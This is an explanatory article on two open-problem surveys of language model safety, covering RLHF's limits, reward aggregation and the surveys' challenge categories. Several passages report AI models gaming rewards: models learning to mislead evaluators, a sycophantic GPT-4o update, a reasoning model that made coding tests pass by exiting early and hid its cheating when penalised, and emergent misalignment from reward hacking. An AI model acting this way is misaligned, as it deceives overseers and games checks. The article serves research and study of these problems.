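# Open-problem surveys of language model safety: how they divided the field into scientific, methodological and sociotechnical challenges

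## What these surveys are, and how a language model is trained

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that developers train on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next, and then adapt to follow instructions. ChatGPT and Claude are products built on such models. Safety research aims to keep these models from doing harm and to get them to do what their developers intend. In 2023 and 2024, large groups of researchers published long papers, called open-problem surveys, in which they listed unsolved problems in this research, sorted them into groups and invited other people to work on them.

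Two of these surveys stand out. The earlier, *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, July 2023), covers the weaknesses of RLHF, the method by which companies use people's judgements of a model's answers to change how it behaves. It has 32 authors, most of them at universities. In their announcement on the forum LessWrong, *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of RLHF*, they said they had reviewed over 250 papers. The journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* published the survey later that year, and the authors also had a poster at ICLR, a large machine learning conference, in 2025.

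*Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (Anwar, Saparov and colleagues, April 2024) covers the safety of language models as a whole. Its 42 authors identify 18 challenges, which they call foundational because assuring safety would be very difficult without overcoming them, and pose more than 200 research questions. The main text is about 100 pages long, excluding references. The same journal accepted the survey on 2 September 2024, after peer review, and published it on 17 September.

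Seven people co-wrote both papers: Stephen Casper, Usman Anwar, David Krueger, Javier Rando, Peter Hase, Lauro Langosco and Tomasz Korbak. Casper is first author of the earlier paper and a major contributor to the later one, which Anwar leads. Anwar is also listed midway through the earlier paper's authors. Anwar and colleagues refer readers to the earlier paper for the limits of RLHF. Agreement between the two surveys is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between two unrelated groups would be, but it is still some evidence, since 35 of the 42 later authors had no part in the earlier paper.

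### What an open-problem survey does

Both surveys contain plenty of literature review, which a reader can check against the published work for important results that were missed or misreported. But writing the surveys also required deciding which unsolved questions deserve several years of someone's work, and which of those questions belong together. Published results can't settle those decisions.

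How a survey groups problems affects how people study them. For example, a student who finds jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse) listed under security will probably look for a supervisor who knows computer security. If the survey lists jailbreaks under the limits of training, the student may well spend years on training methods instead.

Anwar and colleagues openly aim to steer researchers, mainly junior ones and those new to the area, toward promising problems. They say they do not attempt a comprehensive survey of any area. Each question is meant to be roughly enough work for a dissertation, and each challenge stands on its own, so readers can take them in any order. On the survey's project website, each challenge has a title that usually states a problem ("Safety-Performance Trade-offs are Poorly Understood"), a paragraph on why it matters,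 and a numbered list of research questions to pursue. One question is whether developers could build LLM "savants" that excel in some fields but stay ignorant of dangerous ones such as weapons.

The authors gave priority to challenges that they considered unambiguous, ripe for research and highly relevant to harms from current or forthcoming models. They left out systems that do not work with language, challenges they call speculative, and "agent foundations", the theoretical study of what an agent is. A problem's absence from the list is therefore weak evidence that the authors thought it unimportant, because they may have left it out only for being too uncertain or about the wrong kind of system.

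### Why 2023 and 2024

By mid-2023, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a method used to make language models behave, was a key part of training GPT-4, Claude, Google's Bard and Meta's Llama 2-Chat. Casper and colleagues point out that models trained this way had still revealed private information, made things up, leaned towards particular political views and told users what they wanted to hear. Research and product teams knew about many of these failures, but when companies released the models to the public, little published work had set out the method's problems systematically.

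The announcement on LessWrong also complains that RLHF had drifted from its purpose. Paul Christiano, first author of the 2017 paper that popularised the method, had called it a "basic solution", meant to make harder alignment problems easier to work on. The announcement says that RLHF's contribution to making models more capable had come to overshadow its contribution to safety. One reader commented that he had mostly seen "short informal answers" about what was wrong with RLHF, and predicted that the paper would lead to new research because it listed discrete problems that people could tackle. His comment describes the intended use of an open-problem survey well, but it is not evidence that the paper led to new research.

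After the unexpected success of LLMs, many academics felt that research with any impact now required the resources of a large company. Anwar and colleagues say they wrote their survey partly to rebut this view, arguing that academics can still contribute a great deal to alignment and safety. They also criticize the research agendas that the leading LLM companies had published, which in their view lack diversity and mostly promote what each company is already doing.

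The list of 200 dissertation-sized questions is decent support for the rebuttal, and many of the questions need only a small model or one whose internals are public. But cost is an obstacle to studying tampering with pretraining data. The survey estimates that the computing time to train the smallest Llama 2 model cost about $300,000, and the largest more than $2.5 million, and it calls the cost of such experiments prohibitive. It suggests substitutes, such as continuing to train an open model whose data and intermediate versions are available. Academics can do that, but it is mostly the companies that can test whether the results carry over to a full-scale training run.

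### How developers train a language model

In the first stage, pretraining, developers collect an enormous amount of text, much of it from the internet, and have the network repeatedly predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word). After each prediction, the training procedure slightly adjusts the network's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to make the correct token a bit more likely next time. This goes on for a very long time. Predicting chemistry homework, court judgments and forum arguments well requires a lot of information about chemistry, law and people, so the network acquires knowledge and skills as a by-product.

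A language model learns from bad text as readily as from good. According to Anwar and colleagues, a pretrained model can reproduce stereotypes, invent facts, leak private information and give instructions for illegal activities. It is also awkward to use. If a user enters a question, the model may continue with five more, because pages of questions are common on the internet.

The later stages go under the name of finetuning, which means further training on much smaller and more carefully chosen data. It usually begins with instruction tuning, in which developers train the model on requests paired with good replies. Then comes RLHF, and the idea behind it is that people find it easier to recognise a good answer than to write one, let alone to write down a formula for what makes an answer good. It has three steps:

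1. People look at answers from the model, typically two at a time, and say which one is better.
2. Developers use these judgements to train a second network, the reward model, to predict how people would rate an answer.
3. The language model, which researchers call the policy in this setting, produces answers and the reward model scores them. Training makes the kinds of answer that score well more likely.

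Developers use a reward model because people could never rate as many answers as the third step requires. In practice, they repeat the process several times, collecting new judgements as the model changes. They often add a penalty that keeps the model from moving too far from its pretrained version. Some of the feedback can also come from another language model given a grading rubric. *Towards Statistical Verification for Trustworthy AI*, an abstract from 2026, still describes RLHF and its variant based on AI feedback as widely used methods.

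Two difficulties with this procedure come up in both surveys, and both have everyday counterparts.

Reward hacking is when a machine learning system scores well on the measured objective but fails at the intended one. Similarly, if a call centre pays its staff by the number of calls they finish, some will start hanging up on difficult callers, which raises the count but makes the service worse. RLHF is exposed to reward hacking because the reward model only approximates what people would approve of, and what people approve of is not always good for them. The penalty for moving too far from the pretrained version is partly a defence against this. Casper and colleagues report that without the penalty, language models trained this way often produce nonsensical text.

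The other difficulty is scalable oversight, which means supervising a system well with limited time and knowledge. Someone who hires an electrician can see the light come on, but has neither the time nor the knowledge to check whether the wiring behind the wall is safe. Casper and colleagues define scalable oversight in terms of limited resources and bandwidth, while Anwar and colleagues have in mind evaluation methods that keep working once models reach broadly human-level performance.

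A robotic hand is an example of both at once. Researchers were training it to grasp an object in a three-dimensional environment, using feedback from people who saw only flat images. According to Casper and colleagues, the hand learned to move between the people's viewpoint and the object instead of towards the object. Nobody had been careless or dishonest, but the raters could not tell the difference from the images, so training reinforced the wrong movement.

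### Alignment, safety and assurance

People use these words differently, so Anwar and colleagues define them early on. They use "alignment" to mean intent alignment, which a system has when it is "trying" (their quotation marks) to behave as some human actor intends. For simplicity, they take the actor to be the developer rather than, say, the user. An aligned system can still fail. If a model is trying to work out the correct dose of a drug, as its developer intends, and makes an arithmetic mistake, it is aligned in this sense but not good enough at arithmetic.

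A system is safe to the extent that it is unlikely to contribute to unplanned, undesirable harms. This depends on how people deploy and use the system as well as on its technical properties, so the same model might be safe in one setting and unsafe in another. The survey describes its definition as somewhat expansive for that reason, but also as narrow because it leaves out intentional harm. The definition does not include criteria for what counts as a harm.

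Better alignment can make a system safer, but according to the survey, a developer with bad intentions could also use it to make a system more dangerous. Aligning a system with its developer also doesn't settle what to do when the developer and everybody else want different things.

Assurance is any way of providing evidence that a system is safe or aligned. The evidence can come from tests of the model's behaviour, scientific understanding of how it works, explanations of its internal processing, or proof that the developer followed responsible practices. The word is in the survey's title because a model could be safe without anyone being able to show it, and the survey counts this as a problem just as much as a model that misbehaves.

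### Technical and sociotechnical work

Anwar and colleagues acknowledge that most problems with LLMs are sociotechnical in a broad sense, because people train these systems on text that other people wrote and use them in ways that affect still more people. They reserve the word for challenges that require mainly, though not exclusively, expertise from outside AI, and that require seeing the model as bound up with individuals, companies, the economy and politics. They say work on these challenges differs from technical work in its focus, its methodology and how it evaluates results.

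A company might use a language model to sort job applications. A technical researcher would focus on what the model can do and how it computes its answers, and would usually test it with a benchmark. The benchmark might consist of perhaps a few thousand CVs with known correct rankings and a program that automatically scores the model on measures such as accuracy and error rates.

A sociotechnical researcher would start with how the tool affects applicants and employers, and how the labour market and its politics shape the tool. The researcher might still use the benchmark numbers, as one part of a broader, mostly qualitative analysis that draws on law, philosophy or the social sciences. They might not fix the method in advance, and might let the people affected help design the study. Evaluation then covers things like regulatory compliance, social acceptance and the effect on equality. The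 evaluator's own position in society also counts as a factor in the result, so the paper recommends involving people with different backgrounds and stakes.

The authors think technical and sociotechnical work can overlap. They say they separate the two to direct attention to social problems that researchers might otherwise dismiss as messy or out of scope, and they argue that these problems would persist even if someone solved all the technical ones. They count 13 of their 18 challenges as fully technical and the other five as sociotechnical.

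## The 2023 survey of human feedback: problems sorted by training step

Casper and colleagues sort the problems of RLHF mainly by the training step in which they arise: collecting feedback, fitting the reward model, or training the language model using that reward model. They also write each step as a formula, and many of the problems involve something that a formula leaves out.

### The three steps as formulas

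The formula for collecting feedback is

$$x_i \sim \pi_\theta, \qquad y_i = f(\mathcal{H}, x_i, \epsilon_i)$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the language model, with parameters $\theta$, before this round of training. The model produces an example $x_i$, which might be a pair of answers to the same request. A human $\mathcal{H}$ looks at the example and gives feedback $y_i$, such as "the first answer is better". The function $f$ describes how the person gets from the example to the feedback, and $\epsilon_i$ is random noise, such as a slip of the mouse. The person's desires are assumed to fit some reward function, a rule that gives each example a numerical score for how good it is.

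Next, developers fit the reward model $\hat{r}_\phi$, whose parameters are $\phi$, by making this quantity as small as possible:

$$L(\phi) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(y_i,\, \hat{r}_\phi(x_i)\big) + \lambda_r(\phi)$$

The sum runs over the $n$ examples in the dataset. The loss $\ell$ grows as the reward model's scores diverge from the person's feedback. The last term, $\lambda_r$, is a regulariser that discourages the reward model from fitting quirks of the dataset.

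In the final step, developers look for new parameters $\theta_{\text{new}}$ for the language model that make this quantity as large as possible:

$$R(\theta_{\text{new}}) = \mathbb{E}\big[\hat{r}_\phi(x)\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[\lambda_p(\theta, \theta_{\text{new}}, x)\big]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ means an average over examples $x$ that the new model produces. The term $\lambda_p$ is usually the penalty for moving too far from the old model.

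The human appears only in the first formula. From then on, whatever the person wanted but the feedback did not convey is lost.

In an appendix, Casper and colleagues list what is wrong with the first formula. There are many evaluators, their values may not fit a reward function, their feedback depends on the context, and people often help to produce the examples. The corrected version is

$$y_i = f\big(\mathcal{H}_j,\, c_i,\, v(x_i, \pi_\theta)\big)$$

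In the corrected formula, $\mathcal{H}_j$ is one evaluator from a population, $c_i$ is the context in which that evaluator works, and $v$ turns the example into what the evaluator sees. For the robotic hand, $v$ turned a three-dimensional scene into a flat image. The appendix has no method for training a model with this formula and presents it as a prompt for future work.

### Tractable and fundamental problems

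The survey also labels every problem as tractable or fundamental. A problem is tractable if better RLHF could reasonably address it, and fundamental if overcoming it would take a method that is no longer RLHF. Together, the two ways of sorting give this table:

| Step | Tractable | Fundamental |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback | Finding representative evaluators and getting good feedback from them; evaluators' harmful opinions; evaluators who poison the data; careless mistakes; evaluators who can't see everything relevant; biased choice of examples | Tasks too difficult for people to judge; people can be misled; cost against quality of data; richness against efficiency of feedback |
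| Reward model | Evaluating reward models is difficult and expensive | One person's values are hard to fit into a reward function; one reward function can't represent a diverse society; reward models generalise badly even from correct labels; optimising an imperfect reward leads to reward hacking |
| Policy | Reinforcement learning is hard to do well; adversaries can exploit the policy; biases from pretraining; loss of variety in outputs | Bad behaviour after release despite correct rewards; a tendency to seek power |
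| Joint training | The reward model and the policy shift each other's data; using labels efficiently without overfitting | None |

In total, 13 problems are labelled tractable and 10 fundamental. Four of the five reward model problems are labelled fundamental. None of the joint training problems are, since they are mostly about timing. If developers collect fresh human judgements too often, they waste labels, and if they wait too long, the policy starts producing outputs that the reward model scores unreliably.

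A second appendix gives a reason for each label, often in one sentence. The reasons show that the label has little to do with how hard a problem is. Casper and colleagues label adversarial exploitation of the policy tractable because more robust training would still be RLHF, even though they concede that guaranteed robustness against realistic attacks has not yet been achieved. They label bad generalisation by the reward model fundamental because no finite sample can represent every possible input, although they write that better sampling can and should address it. Careless mistakes can never disappear entirely either, but they count as tractable. They call five of the 23 classifications marginal, including these three, and describe the whole distinction as soft.

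Abandoning RLHF would not help with some of the fundamental problems. Any method that needs people's time has to trade the quality of their work against its cost. The only reason the appendix gives for agents' tendency to seek power is that power is useful to them, which is true however they are trained. It also describes the difficulty of representing a diverse society as a limitation of AI alignment itself rather than of RLHF. So "fundamental" is best read as "better RLHF won't fully solve this", which leaves open whether anything else would.

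The evidence for the label is strongest where people judge difficult work. Saunders and colleagues (2022), whom Casper and colleagues cite, asked people to find errors in model-written summaries. The evaluators had unlimited time but still missed more than half of the critical errors. More time or better pay might reduce careless mistakes, but this result suggests they would not be enough for difficult tasks.

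### How comparisons can favour the worse option

A choice between two examples does not show how strongly the person prefers one to the other. Casper and colleagues illustrate why this matters with two kinds of action, A and B. An evaluator always judges A to be worth 1. The evaluator recognises B as worth 10 in 40% of cases, but overlooks its value in the other 60% and judges it worth 0.

On average, the evaluator values B at 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 0 = 4, four times as much as A. But A wins the 60% of comparisons in which B gets a 0.

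Developers usually turn comparisons into rewards with the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for ranking things by paired comparisons. In this model, the probability that A beats B depends only on the gap between their rewards, $d = r_A - r_B$:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-d}}$$

If $P$ is this probability, the average loss per comparison is $-0.6 \ln P - 0.4 \ln(1 - P)$. The loss is lowest at $P = 0.6$, where the predicted share of wins equals the observed share. The reward model then scores A higher than B by $d = \ln(0.6/0.4) = \ln 1.5 \approx 0.41$.

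More data would not change this, because a million comparisons would only measure the same gap more precisely. Raising B's value would not change it either. If the evaluator judged B to be worth 1,000 in those 40% of cases, B's average would be 400, but the evaluator would still prefer A 60% of the time.

The last step of training then acts on the gap. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) shows that, under the usual penalty, the ideal solution gives each response a new probability proportional to its old probability times $e^{\beta r}$, where $r$ is the response's reward and $\beta$ sets how strongly training favours reward over staying close to the old model. Suppose the model starts by choosing A and B equally often, for an average value to the evaluator of 2.5. Training lowers this average even though every step works as designed. With $\beta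 = 1$, the model chooses A 60% of the time and the average falls to 2.2. With $\beta = 10$, it chooses A 98% of the time and the average falls to about 1.05.

Casper and colleagues describe the general pattern as favouring a high median over a high average. The median value is 1 for A and 0 for B, so A wins. This is right in some settings. For example, a patient choosing between two treatments may well prefer the dependable one. The problem is that the developer never made this choice, because it came with using comparisons.

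Asking evaluators for a number instead would reveal that B is sometimes worth 10. But people find scoring harder than comparing, are often badly calibrated, and may use the scale differently, so that one gives a 7 where another gives a 5. Corrections and written comments carry even more information, but corrections take effort and skill, and comments are hard to turn into a reward. This is the trade-off between richness and efficiency in the table.

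### One reward function for many people

The arithmetic is the same if 40% of people value B at 10 and the rest have no use for it, rather than one evaluator sometimes overlooking B's value. The reward model cannot tell these two cases apart. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) call the missing information hidden context, meaning anything that affects the feedback but is not an input to the reward model. It can include the evaluator's identity, the day of the week, or the instructions the evaluator received. Siththaranjan and Hadfield-Menell also co-wrote the 2023 survey.

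Evaluators often disagree. Casper and colleagues cite three well-known RLHF papers in which evaluators agreed with each other, or with the researchers, between 63% and 77% of the time. Two people choosing at random between two options would agree 50% of the time. If every comparison divided people in the same proportion, those rates would correspond to splits of between roughly 75–25 and 87–13. The figures do not show how much of the disagreement comes from carelessness and how much from people wanting different things, and standard training treats all of it as noise.

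Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the harm with a hypothetical company that trains a chatbot to advise American high school students on college admissions, and asks its customers which answers they find helpful. Most of the customers come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which is for low-income students, so training makes the chatbot mention it less. This is slightly more convenient for the majority, but poorer students lose information they need to work out how to pay for college.

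According to the 2023 survey, the majority wins when preferences differ. That is correct for two options, but Siththaranjan and colleagues show that with more options something else happens. Reward learning ranks them by Borda count, a voting rule from the 18th century. An option's Borda count is its average probability of winning against the other options:

$$BC(a) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|} \sum_{b \in \mathcal{A}} p(a, b)$$

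Here $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of options, $|\mathcal{A}|$ is its size, and $p(a, b)$ is the share of comparisons between $a$ and $b$ that $a$ wins. Their theorem covers an idealised case with unlimited data, every pair equally likely to be compared, and a reward model that can give any score to any option. When the loss is at its minimum, each option's predicted average win rate must match its observed one (apart from a small correction if there is a regulariser). A higher reward always means a higher predicted win rate, so the options with the highest observed win rates must have the highest rewards.

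A reward model's scores can differ from majority rule. Suppose 60 of 100 evaluators prefer answer X to answer Y, so X gets the higher reward. Then the model also produces Z, a slightly worse version of Y. The 60 evaluators rank the answers X, Y, Z, and the other 40 rank them Y, Z, X. X wins 60% of its comparisons against each of the others. Y wins 40% against X and 100% against Z, for an average of 70%. The reward model now scores Y highest, although 60% of the evaluators still prefer X to Y.

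Z is in the data only because the language model happened to write it. Halpern and colleagues regard this as a particular danger for language models, which produce many near-copies of the same answer. They describe a fix that gives less weight to answers with many close neighbours. It works, but the result depends on how the developer chooses to measure closeness between answers.

Smaller choices, even ones that look like data cleaning, can also change the winner. Halpern and colleagues report that many developers replace a divided vote with a single label for the majority's choice before they fit the reward model. With X, Y and Z, this makes X the winner again, because X beats each of the others in a majority vote.

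Borda count also rewards insincere voting, as Siththaranjan and colleagues point out. Suppose 21 of the sixty people who prefer X falsely claim to like Z better than Y. The average for Y then drops to 59.5%, just below X's 60%, and X wins. The 2023 survey lists evaluators who poison data as a tractable problem, to be solved by choosing evaluators better and checking their work. These measures could well catch someone who plants a backdoor, but they are much less likely to catch 21 people who give plausible but false answers.

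An actual reward model is a neural network that scores every answer with the same parameters, which makes further failures possible. Halpern and colleagues present a proof that such a model can give the lower score to an answer that every evaluator prefers, because the parameters that best fit the many other comparisons may reverse this preference. The proof concerns constructed cases with a linear reward model, though later work has extended it to richer models. The proof does not show how often this happens in practice.

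### What better aggregation can and can't do

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, in general, no method can recover the ranking of options by average value from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data. A better way of fitting the reward model therefore would not fully restore the lost information. This supports the label "fundamental", at least for feedback that consists only of comparisons.

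Siththaranjan and colleagues found a way to detect the problem, though. They trained reward models that give each answer a range of possible scores instead of one, with a wide range where the data conflict. They tested these on a public dataset in which some evaluators had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. A standard reward model trained on both kinds of judgement preferred the harmful answer to the safe one on 25.1% of jailbreak prompts. Scoring each answer by the low end of its range reduced this rate to 13.4% in their best version, but also reduced accuracy at recognising helpful answers from 68.2% to 66.2%. These figures measure the reward models' preferences, and the researchers did not train a chatbot using the models.

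It also helps to ask each person for more than one comparison. With only one, a population that doesn't care looks the same as one evenly divided between strong opposing views. According to Halpern and colleagues, two comparisons per person are enough to tell such populations apart under mild conditions, and a developer could then aim for whatever balance between groups seems right.

Another approach drops the reward model. In Nash learning from human feedback, developers train the language model to produce answers that people would prefer to those of any rival model. This matters when majority preferences run in a circle, with X beating Y, Y beating Z and Z beating X, because no set of scores can represent that pattern. A model trained with Nash learning can give each of the three answers some of the time.

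Halpern and colleagues compare the two methods by the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average value to the average value the method achieves. This ratio depends on $\eta$, which measures how reliably people choose the option they value more. For RLHF without the penalty, the worst-case ratio grows at least in proportion to $\eta$ and at most with its square. With one comparison per person, no method can guarantee a ratio below about $\eta/2$, and Nash learning achieves this bound. More decisive evaluators make the worst case worse because, when people choose the better option almost every time, a tiny preference and an enormous one produce the same data.

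Nash learning has no reward model, so it is not RLHF by the survey's definition. It still loses value in the worst case because it learns from the same comparisons. Developers can also train separate reward models for different groups, or fit one to each user. They then don't have to assume that everyone agrees, but someone still has to decide which group's model to use for a given request. Models fitted to individual users may also confirm what each user already thinks.

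In the 2023 survey, Casper and colleagues wrote that no algorithm can align one system with groups whose views conflict. They compared this to democracy, which also fails to satisfy everyone but tends to be more acceptable than the alternatives. They recommended studying RLHF through social choice theory, the mathematical study of collective decisions. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024), a position paper, takes up the same idea and extends it to choosing which people give feedback and what kind they give.

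### Where the social questions went

Because the survey sorts problems by training step, it lists the question of whose values a model should follow under the reward model, as a case of fitting the wrong kind of function. It lists the question of who the evaluators are under feedback and labels it "tractable". Casper and colleagues report that roughly half of OpenAI's evaluators were Filipino or Bangladeshi nationals and roughly half were between 25 and 34 years old, while 68% of those Anthropic hired were white. OpenAI also selected evaluators for agreement with its researchers' judgements. The survey suggests studying and improving how companies choose and train evaluators.

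Choosing who sits on a panel and choosing how to combine their answers are both decisions about whose preferences count, though the survey's grouping makes this easy to miss. A company could solve the tractable problem by recruiting a perfectly representative panel, then combine the panel's answers by Borda count without anyone having chosen that rule.

Governance has a separate section after the technical ones. It mentions independent audits, certification and bans on releasing systems that fail critical standards, but its most concrete contribution is a list of what companies should disclose to the public or to auditors when they use RLHF in high-stakes applications:

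- **Feedback:** what data went into pretraining; how the company chose and trained its evaluators; how it chose the examples, and what it did against poisoning if they came from the public; what type of feedback it collected; how it checked quality and consistency between evaluators.
- **Reward model:** the loss function and how it treats disagreement; the results of evaluating the reward model, including deliberate attempts to make it fail.
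- **Policy:** the results of evaluating the trained model, including deliberate attempts to make it fail and tests for risky abilities such as deceiving people.
- **The system as a whole:** audits inside and outside the company; expected risks and failures; plans for monitoring and correcting failures after release.

The grouping by step is useful here because an auditor can match most items to problems in the table. From the item on disagreement, for example, an auditor could learn whether the company had treated a 60–40 split as noise. Casper and colleagues suggest private disclosure to auditors where publication could help others build models that people might misuse.

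The survey discusses labour and equality in a paragraph at the end of its governance section. It reports that OpenAI paid Kenyan workers less than two US dollars an hour for mentally and emotionally demanding work, and warns that profits from powerful AI could end up with a few people. None of the 11 items on its disclosure list covers pay or working conditions, although the survey links both to data quality elsewhere. Evaluators who earn a fixed amount per example have a reason to cut corners, and the appendix lists better working conditions as a remedy for careless mistakes. The survey could therefore have discussed pay under the feedback step and included it in the disclosure list.

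### Later evidence on misleading models

In 2023, the claim that models can exploit people's mistakes rested largely on an argument about incentives. Training rewards whatever evaluators approve of, so a wrong answer they approve of gets the same reward as a right one. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether this happens with real people in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*.

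They trained small models, with about 7 billion parameters, on two tasks. In one, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice, and an evaluator had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other, the model wrote a program, and an evaluator had ten minutes to judge it and could run tests. Thirty-five freelancers evaluated the answers, and ten students evaluated the programs.

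After RLHF, evaluators approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of the models' outputs, but the models hardly got better at the tasks. The share of wrong answers to questions that evaluators accepted rose from 41% to 65% with one reward model and from 47% to 70% with another. The share of wrong programs they accepted rose from 30% to 48%. Wen and colleagues found that the trained models invented more convincing evidence and wrote faulty programs that were harder to read.

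In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll cast doubt on this apparently strong support for the survey. They examined the code and report major bugs that made the training unrealistic and unusually prone to reward hacking. After correcting one of the experiments, they found no evidence for the original claims, though they acknowledge in the blog version of their critique that their own counter-evidence is "only partial". Micah Carroll is also an author of the 2023 survey, so the critique does not come from people who dismiss the survey's concerns.

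In a version of the critique on LessWrong, the critics doubt only how far models act on the incentive to mislead when companies train them on feedback from hired annotators. They add that user feedback differs in important ways. The argument about incentives therefore still stands, but the experiment's percentages are weak evidence of how large the effect is in ordinary RLHF.

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, that flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive plans. OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (May 2025), the company said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had kept the flattery in check. Some expert testers had felt that something was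 slightly off, but OpenAI released the update after its automated tests and a small user trial looked good.

Casper and colleagues gave two warnings in the survey that closely fit this case. The first was that cost would push companies towards free data from users, which can be biased. The second was that developers judge reward models by human approval, which is also what they train them on, so testing can miss the same faults as training. But GPT-4o is poor evidence that the problem is fundamental, because OpenAI fixed the immediate fault by returning to an earlier version that it had also trained with RLHF. The case shows that companies can fail to notice flattery, but also that they can reduce it by choosing better rewards.

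### Rewards from a program instead of a person

Since 2024, developers have increasingly trained models with verifiable rewards, which come from a program that checks the answer. The program compares the model's answer to a math problem with the known answer, or runs tests on its code. In its January 2025 report on the reasoning model R1, the Chinese company DeepSeek said it had avoided learned reward models for reasoning tasks because they were prone to reward hacking in large-scale training.

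Wen and colleagues made a small comparison that is relevant here, though the bugs may affect it too. When they rewarded actual correctness, the models improved at the tasks and misled people far less often. But a program that checks too little can judge answers as poorly as a hurried person. In the main programming experiment, the reward was also a program, and it ran only the two simplest tests for each problem, out of about 34 on average, to imitate the few simple tests that evaluators tend to write.

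Later work found the same weakness in the training of large models. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (OpenAI, March 2025) reported that one of the company's reasoning models had learned to make coding tests pass without solving the problem, for example by making the program exit before the tests ran. When the researchers also penalised the model for thinking about cheating, it learned to cheat without mentioning it. This resembles the survey's warning that failures under RLHF will tend to be hard for people to notice, although here the original reward did not come from people.

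Anthropic researchers studied such cheating in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025). They gave a model information about ways to cheat, then trained it on coding tasks from the company's real training runs. The model learned to cheat and also began to behave badly in other settings, an example of finetuning that generalises badly. The researchers supplied the information and chose tasks they knew were vulnerable, so the result does not show how often models learn this on their own.

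On tasks with a checkable answer, verifiable rewards avoid seven of the survey's ten fundamental problems. No evaluator can misjudge difficult work or be misled, and there is no trade-off over the cost or type of human feedback, although good tests still cost money. There is also no learned reward model that could generalise badly, and no need to represent one person's values or a whole society's in a single function. The other three problems remain: reward hacking, bad behaviour after release despite correct rewards, and the tendency to seek power. Some of the survey's tractable problems also remain, such as the loss of variety in outputs.

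Reward hacking is a problem of optimising any imperfect measure, as Casper and colleagues suggest when they call many of their problems instances of broader ones in machine learning. The survey was right to warn that better RLHF would not remove reward hacking, but replacing RLHF has not removed it either. The problem of disagreement has changed less than one would expect from the count of seven. DeepSeek still used reward models trained on human preferences for general requests, because no program can check, for example, whether a chatbot should tell students about the Pell Grant.

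## The 2024 survey of foundational challenges: its three categories and the scientific one

Anwar and colleagues grouped their 18 challenges roughly by the kind of work each one needs: scientific understanding of how language models work, better methods for developing and deploying them, or research that draws heavily on fields outside AI. Casper and colleagues could sort problems by training step because they were writing about a single method, but Anwar and colleagues covered language model safety as a whole, which has no such sequence.

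### How the authors chose the challenges

"Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models" covers problems that stand in the way of that assurance, with a preference for those that were relatively undisputed and ready for research. For more speculative dangers, it refers readers to other work, including a 2020 research agenda by Andrew Critch and David Krueger. Krueger is also the survey's last author, so disbelief in these dangers is unlikely to be the reason it omits them.

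They also omitted several research programmes on purpose. Besides agent foundations, they left out provable safety, which aims to build systems whose good behaviour is proved mathematically rather than inferred from tests. They didn't cover cooperative AI or the general theory of deep learning as separate topics either.

The survey does not follow these limits strictly. Its challenge about groups of agents borrows a lot from cooperative AI, and the one about scale includes questions that a general theory of deep learning would have to answer. It even includes mesa-optimisation, the idea that a network might contain an optimiser of its own, which was a largely theoretical concern when researchers named it in 2019.

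The survey warned that some challenges on its list might disappear as models improved, others might change form, and new ones would probably turn up.

### The 18 challenges and their 214 questions

| Category | Challenge | What is unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific understanding (68 questions) | In-context learning | How a model picks up a task from its prompt |
| | Estimating capabilities | How to tell what a model can and can't do |
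| | Effects of scale | Which abilities appear as models grow, and why |
| | Reasoning | Whether scale or better training will cure the flaws in models' reasoning |
| | Agents | What new risks come with models that act on their own |
| | Groups of agents | How to keep agents safe together, when each may be safe alone |
| | Safety against performance | How much usefulness safety costs, and whether the cost is avoidable |
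| Development and deployment methods (63 questions) | Pretraining | How to keep harmful text from shaping the model |
| | Finetuning | How to make more than superficial changes to behaviour |
| | Evaluation | How to get test results that people can trust |
| | Interpretability | How to explain accurately what happens inside a model |
| | Jailbreaks and prompt injection | How to stop attackers from steering a model through its input |
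| | Poisoning and backdoors | How to find and remove behaviour that someone planted in training |
| Sociotechnical challenges (83 questions) | Values | Which values a model should follow, and who decides |
| | Misuse | How to limit harm from abilities that also have good uses |
| | Trustworthiness | How to deal with bias, unreliability and overreliance |
| | Economic effects | What happens to jobs, inequality and education |
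| | Governance | Which rules and institutions could work |

Although the survey's stated focus is mainly technical, the sociotechnical category has the most questions, with nearly 17 per challenge compared with about ten in each of the other two. Governance alone has 34, half as many as the entire scientific category.

Within the scientific category, the survey lists 18 questions on the effects of scale and only six on agents. According to the survey, people in early 2024 were using language models mainly for search and chat, so there was much less experience with agents to draw on. Question counts are also a poor measure of importance, since one numbered question often contains three or four separate ones.

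### The case for a scientific category

Anwar and colleagues argue by analogy with engineering. A bridge designer uses physics to calculate whether a bridge will stand under loads it has never carried, and doesn't have to test it with every possible combination of lorries. Anwar and colleagues also cite aircraft, nuclear reactors and spacecraft, and think that assuring the safety of such systems would be unlikely, if not impossible, without the underlying science.

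Developers of language models have no comparable calculation. They can test a model on many thousands of prompts, but users will write millions of others, and the developers would need some kind of theory to know how far the results carry over. According to the survey, language models also resemble complex systems, in which unexpected behaviour can emerge, so tests alone may not be enough.

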